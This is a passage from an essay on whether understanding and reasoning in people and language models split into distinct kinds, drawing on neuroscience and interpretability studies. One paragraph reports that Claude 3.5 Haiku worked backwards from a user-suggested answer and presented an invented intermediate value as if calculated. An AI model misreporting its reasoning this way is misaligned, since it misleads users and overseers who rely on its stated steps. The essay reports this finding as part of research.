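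Chen and colleagues show the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION uses Newton's physics to calculate the distance:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

Here *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, while LOOK-UP's measurements include its effects. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist called Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode accepts both scores but thinks EQUATION has the deeper understanding, because it represents how distance depends on time.

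Dr Benchmark might change his mind if the test included times that are not in the table. Asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION answers 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has nothing to return unless somebody happened to measure that interval. Suppose that every question on the original test was about a time in the table, and that a fraction *n* of the questions on a new test are not. If EQUATION does equally well on both sorts of question, it still scores 76%, while LOOK-UP scores

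$$83\% \times (1 - n)$$

EQUATION does better when *n* is more than about 8.4%. So a supporter of the ability-based account can favour either program, depending on which abilities she thinks matter. Chen and colleagues note that AI researchers usually care about success on new cases, which favours EQUATION.

The model-based account needs a similar decision about which internal properties count. One network predicted taxi routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. It had an inaccurate internal representation of the city. Even an accurate representation may not be enough. If somebody's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she usually misapplied it, we might hesitate to say that she understood it.

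Either account can have extra requirements, such as one about a system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations. It has never encountered another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must think that understanding depends partly on a system's past.

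That may be right about what "understand" means, but it can't justify a split like the one neuroscientists made in memory. The example is designed so that the system's grasp of Alex and its grasp of Alex B. involve the same internal workings and the same abilities, so everything we learn about one will hold for the other. Griffiths classified emotions by their evolutionary history because shared history usually comes with shared mechanisms, but here the histories differ and the mechanism is the same.

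The other optional requirement is experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, not that she misuses the word. Some philosophers think that conscious imagination matters even for understanding physical facts. Most people can make little of the statement that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth until they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues say that seeing this comparison might give people a much deeper understanding or an entirely different kind, perhaps one that a system without consciousness can't have. They don't choose between these possibilities, and it is hard to see what evidence would decide between them without an accepted way to measure experience.

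Chen and colleagues call their framework a "menu of options". Readers may use one account or several, so the framework suits pluralists. But Chen and colleagues do not defend any of the accounts or claim that the menu is a list of kinds. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about what each of the two programs does. They disagree about what counts as understanding, much as doctors might disagree about whether heatstroke counts as a fever.

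The accounts also differ on what makes understanding deeper. On one model-based view, a system that represents Newton's laws understands planetary motion more deeply than one that represents only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based view, understanding is deeper when it allows a wider range of successes. Saying that a system "understands to some degree" therefore means little until we know which account the speaker has in mind.

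The two main accounts may be closer in practice than they look. To test whether EQUATION can handle new cases, we have to decide which changes matter. We know to vary the time rather than the colour only because we already have an idea of what a good model of falling objects would include. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the accounts converge for this reason.

### Understanding outside the language system

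*What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) opens with examples including the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which many readers think sounds fine before they realise that it doesn't mean anything. The paper's proposal comes from neuroscience and is the one most like the split in memory.

The human brain has a *core language system*, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people hear speech, read or talk, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. Casto and colleagues think this system achieves only *shallow* understanding. It recognises words, works out how they fit together and builds a rough representation of the sentence's meaning from patterns in how people talk. *Deep* understanding also requires a mental model of the situation the sentence describes. To build one, the brain must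 export information from the language system to regions that deal with minds, objects or places and also respond to things other than language.

They think the language system is shallow for two main reasons. It responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park, so it seems not to check sentences against knowledge of the world. Even severe damage to the language areas can also leave people's ability to think about the world intact. Such patients are the opposite of Pritchard's child, who understood the sentence about the wiring but did not understand the fire itself.

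The best evidence for exportation involves other people's minds. In many studies, participants read a short story and choose an ending that depends on what a character believes. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the right side of the brain, responds strongly. It doesn't respond strongly when a logically similar story depends on a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. It also responds when participants read about somebody's beliefs without answering a question, and when they watch silent films that make them think about what people believe or want. Someone who reads about Mary and the mouldy Pringles is probably using this region.

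The evidence about other subjects is weaker. Brain regions that help people predict how objects will behave respond more to verbal problems about physical situations than to those about social situations. Preliminary studies suggest that regions for navigation respond to written descriptions of places. In a well-known experiment, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas in or next to those that control the mouth, arm and leg. But researchers disagree about when this happens and whether it is necessary for understanding. Attempts to replicate some other findings that link language to perception and movement have failed.

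Poldrack's warning about reverse inference applies here, since Casto and colleagues infer what people are doing from where their brains are active. They respond by recommending the use of regions that are rarely active without a particular mental process. In Poldrack's formula, such a region has a low *P*(*A* | not *L*), with *L* now standing for that process, so activity there is much better evidence of the process than activity in Broca's area was of language. They also recommend locating each region separately in every participant, because averaging several brains can blur a specialised region into its neighbours.

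Even with good scans, the hypothesis is difficult to test. Casto and colleagues say that exporting information is necessary for deep understanding but may not be enough, as when someone tries to picture a confusing description and fails. They also admit that there is no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood something. Until there is one, a critic cannot show that somebody understood a story deeply without exporting anything.

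Casto and colleagues attribute "shallow" and "deep" understanding to different systems, although the words suggest a difference of degree. The distinction also meets Craver's condition that two capacities be distinguishable by their circumstances as well as their mechanisms, because only language strongly engages the language system, while a silent film can engage the system for thinking about minds. Of the divisions discussed so far, this one is therefore the most promising as a division into kinds.

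"Deep understanding" probably covers several kinds of understanding. Like "nondeclarative memory", it groups together whatever lies outside a particular system. Working out what Mary believes and how wet glue gets from one piece of wood to another seem to involve different brain regions, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. If so, we should replace "understanding" with one term for the shallow sort and several for the deep sorts.

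A defender of unity could answer that shallow and deep understanding are stages of one process, since the first feeds into the second, and that they are like the parts of Scarantino's elephant, which differ but work together. That may be true when someone is absorbed in a novel. But the process often seems to stop early, for instance when people exchange pleasantries with a receptionist, and Casto and colleagues don't know how much everyday conversation goes beyond shallow understanding.

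They consider GPT-2 (2019) and other early language models the clearest examples of shallow understanding, but do not say the same of later ones. Even models trained only on text can develop specialised parts that resemble the brain's division between language and other thinking. So researchers need to look inside a current model to tell whether its understanding is more than shallow.

### Features, facts and principles

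Beckmann and Queloz (2025) had already proposed a division based on such findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding something to mean grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what a model connects. *Conceptual* understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects different things factually, as in the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. *Principled* understanding connects many facts through a rule.

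Their example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether by name or as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and also in response to pictures. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. To test whether the feature was just a side effect of what the model was really using, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature evidently affected the model's output, although researchers still debate how reliably the method used to find it identifies features that models actually use.

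A model can store a simple fact as a link between features. For instance, when the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, weights in a later part of the network can activate the feature for San Francisco. Models can also track facts that change. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of every square from the model's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered its internal record of a square, the model chose moves that would be legal only on the altered board.

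Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to the ordinary use of "understanding" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features that respond most strongly to that word were active.

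Lindsey and colleagues tested whether those features mattered by artificially reducing their activity. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, another possible cause of the woman's pain. So the model had represented a diagnosis and used it to choose a question, rather than going directly from the listed symptoms to others that often appear beside them in medical texts. This result comes from one prompt and a lightweight model from 2024, so it doesn't show how well Haiku diagnosed patients in general, let alone how a frontier model of late 2026 diagnoses them.

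It is also unclear which tier this result belongs to. A link between preeclampsia and visual disturbances looks like factual understanding, but Beckmann and Queloz include circuits for medical diagnosis in their evidence for principled understanding. A medical student might memorise that preeclampsia affects vision or know how it does so, and the inhibition test doesn't distinguish these cases. This is another case of the abstraction problem, because the same mechanism can be described loosely as a general procedure for diagnosis or in detail as a collection of links.

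### A circuit for clock arithmetic

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do only *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network's clock had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 was 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers trained the network on some of the possible sums with their answers and never gave it a rule.

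The model soon got every sum in its training data right but did badly on the rest, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its score on sums it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this improvement *grokking*. In these experiments, it happened only when the training method penalised large weights, which favours simple general solutions over memorised answers.

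Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one rotation and then the other. Going past 113 brings it back round to the start, just as going past 12 does on a clock. The network then gives every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score. If we ignore how much weight it gives each circle, the score is

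$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

Each *k* is a separate circle on which the numbers go round *k* times as fast. The cosine is 1, its highest value, when *c* is the right answer. One circle isn't enough, because the slow one barely distinguishes the right answer from its neighbours, while a faster one also gives high scores to some answers that are far away. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. Three are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71:

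| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The fast circle rules out 14 and the slow one rules out 69. This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never saw in training.

At various stages of training, the researchers also removed the circuit that does the rotations, to measure how well the network did from memory, and separately removed everything else, to measure how well the circuit did alone. The circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came later, as the penalty on large weights removed those answers. For a while the network had two ways of adding, and no one could have told from its perfect score on the training data which one it was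 using.

This is strong evidence that remembering sums and working them out involved different mechanisms in that network. It is weaker evidence that principled understanding is a kind. A rotation circuit for addition and a circuit for some other rule may share almost nothing except that each works for cases the model has not seen. "Principled understanding" might then be like "vitamin", a category with a good definition whose members have little else in common. To show otherwise, researchers would have to study many such circuits and find that what they learned about some of them held for the rest.

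The tiers don't work well as degrees of understanding either. Beckmann and Queloz arrange them in a hierarchy, with principled understanding at the top. But Nanda and colleagues' network reached the top tier having learned only one addition table. Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned far more facts, yet it adds by combining several rough and exact methods in parallel, an instance of what Queloz and Beckmann now call polyphony. If the tiers were degrees, the tiny network would count as understanding more than Haiku does.

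Beckmann and Queloz further divide principled understanding into *crystallized* understanding, of rules that a model learned in training, and *fluid* understanding, of rules that it works out while solving a new problem. Their main test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to infer the rule. They wrote that language models typically had more trouble discovering such rules than people did. Leading models now score highly on the original version of the test, but a high score doesn't show whether a model worked out each rule from scratch or adapted one that it had learned from similar puzzles in training.

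## What "reasoning" may divide into

Working out the rule behind an ARC-AGI puzzle is reasoning as well as understanding. People have divided reasoning into types since ancient times, usually by how the premises support the conclusion. A *deductive* argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. An *inductive* argument only makes its conclusion more likely, as when someone meets forty friendly labradors and expects the next one to be friendly too. *Causal* reasoning is about what produced something or what a change would lead to, such as whether the lawn would have survived if it had rained.

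A logician can sort arguments in this way without knowing anything about the people who make them. But people can draw the same inference by different processes. Take this syllogism, a deductive argument with two premises:

> All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal.

Given that all men are human and all humans are mortal, one person may conclude that all men are mortal by applying the rule that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Another may picture a group of men inside a larger group of humans, inside a still larger group of mortal things. A third may follow a pattern remembered from similar arguments. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* that psychologists have defended theories of all these sorts. A person may also ignore the premises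 and agree with the conclusion because they already know that men die.

All these people give the same answer, so it doesn't reveal how they reached it. Changing the content can help. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) includes this example:

> Some animals are human beings. All animals are tomatoes. Therefore, some humans are tomatoes.

This argument is valid too, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. Someone who applies rules should accept it, while someone who relies on what they know about tomatoes will probably reject it.

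Anyone who wants to split reasoning into deduction and induction therefore has to show that people use different processes for the two. People might use several processes for deduction and also use one of them for induction.

### Fast and slow thinking

The best-known division by process, *dual-process theory*, distinguishes Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, from Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Reading a shop sign would be Type 1, and working out how many days are left until your birthday would be Type 2.

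*Dual Process Theory* collects the other properties that theorists have attributed to each type. They have described Type 1 thinking as unconscious, associative, evolutionarily old and shared with animals, and Type 2 thinking as conscious, rule-based, evolutionarily recent, uniquely human and linked to language. Type 2 thinking also depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use.

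If these are two kinds, the properties on each list should occur together, and for a common reason. Six either-or properties can combine in 64 ways, but a strict version of the theory allows only two of those combinations. Reading a shop sign seems to violate this, because it is fast, automatic and effortless but also recent, uniquely human and linked to language. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* reports that critics call this the *alignment problem*. It also describes a *unity problem*, the problem of explaining why the properties of each type should go together at all.

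Defenders have responded by shortening the lists. In the most careful current version, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Type 1 processes run by themselves without using working memory, while Type 2 processes need working memory and let people think about hypothetical situations. With these shorter lists, the shop sign is no longer a counterexample, but the theory also predicts less. It doesn't imply that logic belongs to Type 2, since people may have *logical intuitions*, an immediate sense that a conclusion does or doesn't follow.

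Some researchers doubt that there are two types, and think that intuition and deliberation follow the same rules. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* mentions a brain-imaging study that supports them. People judged emotional faces either intuitively or deliberately, and both ways of judging activated shared brain networks rather than distinct ones. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because judging a face is very different from judging a syllogism. The alignment problem is a more serious objection, because it leaves dual-process theorists with only one dependable difference between the types, the use of working memory, and little follows from that difference.

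### Belief bias

Much of the evidence for dual-process theory comes from *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, in which people tended to call believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid. A dual-process theorist can explain this by saying that a quick Type 1 response to the conclusion overrides slower Type 2 logic. Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes supported this explanation by finding that belief bias increased when people had to respond quickly.

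In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued instead that belief bias is a *response bias*. On their account, people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but they say "valid" more readily when they do believe it. In the same way, a teacher can mark a favourite pupil generously and still see which of the pupil's essays are better. Both accounts predict that people will accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, but only the first treats belief bias as a failure of reasoning itself.

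### Deduction and induction in the brain

Early brain scans of people doing deduction gave such inconsistent results that Vinod Goel suggested the brain might have no single system for deduction, only a "fractionated system" that it sets up differently for each task. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* describes a later analysis in which Jérôme Prado and colleagues pooled the studies and found a more consistent pattern. A core set of mostly left-sided regions was active in deduction generally. Other regions were active depending on whether the argument used words like "if", words like "all", or relations like "taller than". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive-reasoning brain networks*, combined 38 articles and also found mainly left-sided regions. These results are compatible with deduction being either one kind of reasoning with several varieties or several kinds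 that share some brain regions.

Causal reasoning may be more distinct. *Neural Correlates of Causal Inferences in Discourse Understanding and Logical Problem-Solving* found no brain region that people used both for causal inferences while following a text and for logical problems. But the paper cautions that the experiments it pooled differed in many ways, and an earlier experiment that compared linguistic and logical inferences in the same people found some overlap.

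Kean and colleagues studied both deduction and induction by scanning 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. For induction, participants saw how a list of numbers changed, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and guessed the rule. For comparison, they also applied rules they already knew. For deduction, they judged arguments such as "If the block is large, it isn't yellow; this block is yellow; so it isn't large." This is harder than concluding that a large block isn't yellow. Half the arguments used made-up words, so participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of the world.

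Guessing the rule strongly activated the *multiple demand network*, a set of regions that people use for many difficult tasks. Deductions that people found harder did not activate this network more than easier ones, but they did activate some other frontal and parietal areas. This is some of the better evidence that the logician's division matches a difference in process. However, guessing a rule for lists of numbers is rather like working out a short computer program, and may have little in common with expecting a labrador to be friendly, so "induction" could still cover more than one kind.

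The brain's language areas responded no more to hard deductions than to easy ones. They responded to both about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, and Kean and colleagues attribute this response to reading the words. But comparing hard deductions with easy ones can't detect a process that both require equally, so the scans alone can't show that the language areas contribute nothing to deduction.

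### Reasoning after losing language

Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A. and G.S. had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and had great trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people. They also did puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, both well above the average for their ages.

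Neither patient attempted the "if" arguments, because those require language. Kean and colleagues think the geometric puzzles require deduction, to eliminate wrong answers, but they also require induction. So the patients are better evidence for induction without language than for deduction without it.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion from different patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that earlier case studies relied on people who had mainly lost grammar and could still match single words to pictures. The most severely affected patients in its study could not, and they reasoned poorly. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, Juliana Baldo and colleagues also found that aphasia particularly affected performance on geometric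 puzzles that required reasoning about relations rather than simple visual matching.

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well, so a patient can lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show that people can reason well with very little grammar, but they don't rule out the possibility, raised by the other studies, that individual words play a part.

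### A circuit for syllogisms

A language model may not separate language from reasoning as the brain appears to. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, investigated how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes a syllogism. After "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should give C a higher probability than B. The circuit they found works in four steps:

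1. Some components notice that "A are" came before B last time, so they favour B again.
2. Other components detect that B appears in both premises.
3. Another component uses this to lower the score for B.
4. Later components carry C to the end of the text, where it now beats B.

The model gets the right answer by suppressing a wrong one. None of the people in the example about mortal men reasoned like this, and Kim and colleagues say that human experts don't either.

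Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling it, which made the model worse, and by disabling all the other *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. When the arguments used letters, the circuit alone restored the model's full performance. When they used words, it worked well on its own if the premises were true, but not if they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The researchers then changed the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people" at the end. The change made almost no difference with letters but a large one with words, which suggests that components carrying knowledge of the world were interfering.

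Queloz and Beckmann describe this as a circuit that correctly evaluates arguments by their logical form while content-based mechanisms override it. That description goes further than the experiments show. The circuit completes arguments rather than judging them, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on valid forms, so it might also supply a conclusion where none follows. It was both necessary and sufficient for only five of the 15 forms they tested. On the form "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no C are A", the model was right 4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

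In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether arguments were valid. They generated about 16,000 valid and invalid arguments with plausible or implausible content. The models were released in 2024 and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B judged 78.3% of the test arguments correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B judged 88.9% correctly. The team also scored how unevenly each model performed across the types of argument. Llama scored 30.8 points and Qwen 5.4, so the strength of content bias varies considerably even among small models.

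They then tried to reduce the bias by altering the models' internal activity:

$$\tilde{\phi} = \phi + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

Here *φ* is the activity at one point in the model, *Δφ* is the average difference between activity there before correct answers and before wrong ones, and *α* sets the size and direction of the change. In the models the team examined closely, negative values of *α* generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones. This looks like a change in how readily the model answers "valid", similar to the response bias Dube and colleagues proposed in people.

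For two models that no fixed value of *α* helped, the team chose its sign separately for each argument by comparing the model's activity on that argument with its activity on arguments of known validity. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its unevenness fell from 17.5 points to 4.0. So the model's activity contained information about validity that its answers didn't fully reflect. But the judgments depended partly on the comparison with known arguments, so this doesn't show that the model had a logical procedure of its own and only needed help using it.

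### Answering at once or writing the steps

A model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single trip through its layers. If it must answer immediately, it can do only a limited amount of computation first. If it writes intermediate steps, it can use them as input and gets another forward pass for every token. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a model may therefore get an immediate answer wrong because it had too little computation to use an ability, not because it lacked the ability. Similarly, many people can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

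The alignment problem affects language models too. Written reasoning resembles Type 2 thinking in that it is slower than an immediate answer and the text serves as a sort of working memory. But the other Type 1 and Type 2 properties don't divide neatly between immediate answers and written reasoning. GPT-2's circuit responds to the form of an argument in a single pass, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represented preeclampsia and used it to choose a question without writing out a diagnosis. Valentino and colleagues also cite evidence that written steps improve models' logic without fully removing the influence of plausible content.

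Companies now train *reasoning models* to write many steps before they answer. One method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Another is *distillation*, in which the model learns to imitate steps that a stronger model wrote. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what these methods add to a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text.

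They first grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's written steps by the internal activity that accompanied them. This gave between 5 and 15 recurring moves per model, of the sort a person makes when checking a result, going back to try something else or setting a smaller goal. For each move, they found a change in activity that pushed the base model towards making it. The base model then solved maths problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it and determined when to push and towards which move. They measured how much of the difference between the two models this recovered:

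$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{pushed base model} - \text{base model}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base model}}$$

Among the base models paired with a reasoning model trained only by reinforcement learning, the largest scored 69.5% on a set of school maths problems. The pushes raised its score to 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap to the reasoning model's 97.2%. On a harder set, they closed about 60% of the gap. On average, they closed about 76% of the gap for the four reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, but 11% for the four trained only by distillation. For one model trained with both methods, they closed about 20%.

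The paper's title is therefore true mainly of reinforcement learning, which seems to teach models when to use moves they can already make. Distillation may teach new moves, although Venhoff and colleagues admit that they could have failed to find the right changes for the distilled models. The choice of move also mattered in two models trained by reinforcement learning, where pushing towards a random move reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

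These results suggest splitting reasoning into the ability to make a move and the ability to choose when to make it. A model might know how to check a calculation but rarely do so when it needs to. This division has an advantage over a list of types of inference, because one form of training seems to improve the choice of moves without teaching the moves. But the evidence comes from mathematics and from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies may have used much more reinforcement learning on the frontier models of late 2026, which could have taught those models moves that their base models lacked.

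The experiment also bears on whether written steps produce the final answer or merely accompany it. For the models that used reinforcement learning, the pushes affected only about 5–12% of tokens, yet the answers became much more accurate. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few types of push couldn't contain the answers, so the pushes probably helped by improving the steps. This evidence is indirect because the pushes changed the model's internal activity as well as its text.

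Lindsey and colleagues found that the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote down sometimes matched its internal computation and sometimes did not. They matched when a problem involved the square root of 0.64. Another problem involved the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to find a value for the cosine, then presented that value as if it had calculated it. Haiku is not a reasoning model, but the example shows why researchers cannot rely on steps that look correct and have to check whether changing a step changes the answer.

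### Does a shared error show a shared kind?

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) described how the errors of language models resemble belief bias in people. If people and models make errors in the same way, they may also share a way of reasoning.

Shared errors can be better evidence of this than shared successes, because any sound method leads to the right answer but there are many ways to be wrong. A teacher who finds the same bizarre mistake in two exam papers will suspect copying. She will be less suspicious if both pupils wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because many people make that mistake independently.

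Belief bias is more like the mistake about Sydney. Any system that knows a lot about the world and sometimes confuses "this is true" with "this follows" is likely to have it. Believable conclusions may also come with good arguments more often than absurd ones do, in which case a system could learn to treat believability as a clue that an argument is good. Models could also have picked up the errors from text by people with belief bias, without the mechanism behind them.

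We also can't match a model's mechanism to the human one while psychologists disagree about what the human one is. If Dube and colleagues are right, belief bias in people affects how readily they say "valid". GPT-2 was completing arguments, not judging their validity, and its bias seems to involve attention heads that interfere with the completion. The shared error is therefore only weak evidence that the human and model processes are of the same kind, though it is a reason to investigate whether they are.

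A more detailed match between human and model errors would be more convincing. NeuBAROCO also tests for two other human errors. In a *conversion error*, someone treats "All A are B" as if it meant "All B are A". In an *atmosphere effect*, someone prefers a conclusion that sounds like the premises, such as one with "some" in it after a premise with "some". Researchers could reduce belief bias in a model, as Valentino and colleagues did, and see which of these errors also changed. They could then reduce it in people, for instance by giving them more time, and check whether the same errors changed.

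## The case that understanding is one thing

GPT-2 completes a syllogism by suppressing a wrong answer, which isn't how people do it. Someone who thinks reasoning is a single thing can accept this, because we often class together things that work in different ways. A sundial uses a shadow, a grandfather clock uses a pendulum and most wristwatches use a vibrating quartz crystal, but all three are clocks because they tell the time.

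### Understanding as a role

On this view, "understanding" names a role, and it doesn't matter what fills it. Weiskopf defended the category "concept" in the same way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) finds a similar idea behind research on bees, octopuses and slime moulds. It calls this idea the *cognition thesis*, which is that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures, given the right organisation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an artifact could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs were organised like those of a human brain, whatever happened between them.

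The comparison with clocks is a good answer to anyone who wants to split a category merely because it contains two mechanisms. But knowing that something fills a loosely defined role tells us little else about it. An eighteenth-century sea captain who knew only that he had a clock on board could not conclude that it would keep time in a storm. A pendulum clock would not, and a sundial would be no use at night. Similarly, if "understanding" means giving mostly correct answers about a subject, then GPT-5 and most people understand what Mary knows about her mouldy Pringles. We can predict from this that a person will also know what Mary will do next, but GPT-5 often gets that wrong.

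A defender of the role could define it more strictly. A marine chronometer has to stay accurate for months despite the ship's motion and changes in temperature, so a captain could rely on one without knowing what was inside it. Likewise, "understanding" might require a system to use what it knows wherever it is relevant. This stricter definition would support much better predictions, but it would exclude GPT-5 in Mary's case, and it would sometimes exclude people too. There may be a definition in between that suits both people and models. To find it, researchers would have to check which abilities go together in models, and anyone who wants to split the category needs the same evidence.

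### Do mental states come as a package?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with what they consider a simple observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They then use a series of links between mental states to get from this observation to a whole mind:

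- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them.
- Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and choose answers to questions, can reason.

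Cappelen and Dever treat each of these links as strong evidence that other evidence could outweigh, not as a necessary connection. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't change our minds. So pointing out that a system could conceivably behave as we do without having a mind is no objection to their argument.

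They imagine an "atomist" called Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. Adam can't explain why Claude keeps getting geography questions right. He also has to explain why he would say that a student who gave the same answers knows geography.

This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the links without giving a reason, but there is a reason to be careful with them. A vet who hears a dog's heartbeat can infer that the dog has kidneys, because hearts and kidneys go together in dogs. The same inference would be wrong for a heart-lung machine, which pumps blood during surgery but has no kidneys. We learned the links between mental states mainly from people, and Mancoridis and colleagues found that models get concepts wrong in ways that people don't. So we have to check whether the links hold for models too.

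Cappelen and Dever would probably reply that this is what they call the *performance-existence fallacy*, the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children give bizarre answers to questions and adults remember things that never happened, though both have minds. Cappelen and Dever are right that GPT-5's errors about Mary don't show that it lacks beliefs, but the errors do show that one of its abilities is a poor guide to another, which is what matters for whether to split "understanding".

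Some of the links are also more informative than others. "Anything that has intentions has goals" is close to true by definition. If ChatGPT has intentions, it presumably has goals, but learning this wouldn't help us predict what it will do. The link to reasoning could be more informative if we could use it to predict which problems ChatGPT can solve. Cappelen and Dever accept that we can't, since they say a model might reason badly where people reason well, or well where people reason badly.

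They defend their starting observation by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a success rate they estimate at well over 99%. For example, we rarely mistake a refrigerator for something with beliefs. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions. Success with people and refrigerators is also limited evidence that we judge chatbots correctly, because chatbots talk like people but work very differently.

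Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that understanding is one thing. A dog with a heart also has kidneys, but they are different organs. H.M. had beliefs, goals and intentions, and his case still helped to show that memory is more than one kind of thing. A model could likewise have every mental state that Cappelen and Dever attribute to it, even if "understanding" and "reasoning" each covered several kinds of thing.

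### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that every test draws partly on one general ability. His proposal gives each test a *loading*, which measures how strongly scores on it depend on the general factor:

$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times \text{general factor} + \text{remainder}$$

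The remainder covers luck and whatever is specific to the test. Suppose we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, and that a language model is 2 above average on the general factor. Its scores on three invented tests might be:

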